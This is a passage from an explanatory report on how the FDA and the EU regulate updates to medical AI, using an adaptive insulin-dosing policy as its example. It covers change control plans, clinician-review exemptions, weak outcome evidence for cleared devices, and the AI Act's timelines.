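A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer get future updates authorised in advance. The current US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In August 2025 it replaced the final guidance published in December 2024, which was announced in the Federal Register under the same title (2024). Under the current guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each. The guidance is not legally binding.

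For the insulin policy, a plan might cover retraining every three months on the same inputs and within the same dose range, using the dose map and the other comparisons to validate each update. Widening the range to 10 units would probably need a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission. A policy that updated itself every hour would fit such a plan badly, because the manufacturer would have to validate each change before it reached a patient.

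According to HLC's *AI as health care*, the FDA has been relaxing its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations a clinician can independently review. Having a nurse confirm each dose may not be enough to qualify an insulin policy for this lighter oversight. She can check whether 4 units is reasonable, but she can't check a neural network's value estimates, and exploratory doses are chosen at random rather than for a clinical reason. The developer would have to settle with the FDA whether the policy qualifies before relying on the lighter oversight.

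FDA clearance is also weak evidence that patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the devices the agency had cleared by December 2025. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

### Regulation in the European Union

Medical AI in the EU must comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Under the current rules, an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes.

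Sources disagree about whether the EU already has change control plans. The article on the reform says that the AI Act allows them, while Afdideh and colleagues say that no EU law creates an equivalent to the American pathway. Both are partly right, because Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in advance, but the separate duties under the device regulation still apply. The proposed reform would add change control plans to that regulation too. They would cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, so they would help more with scheduled retraining than with an unexpected problem on the ward.

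Amendments in 2026 postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. MedDeviceGuide puts the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028, with 2 August 2028 as the date for medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime, including its requirement to monitor a device after it goes on sale.
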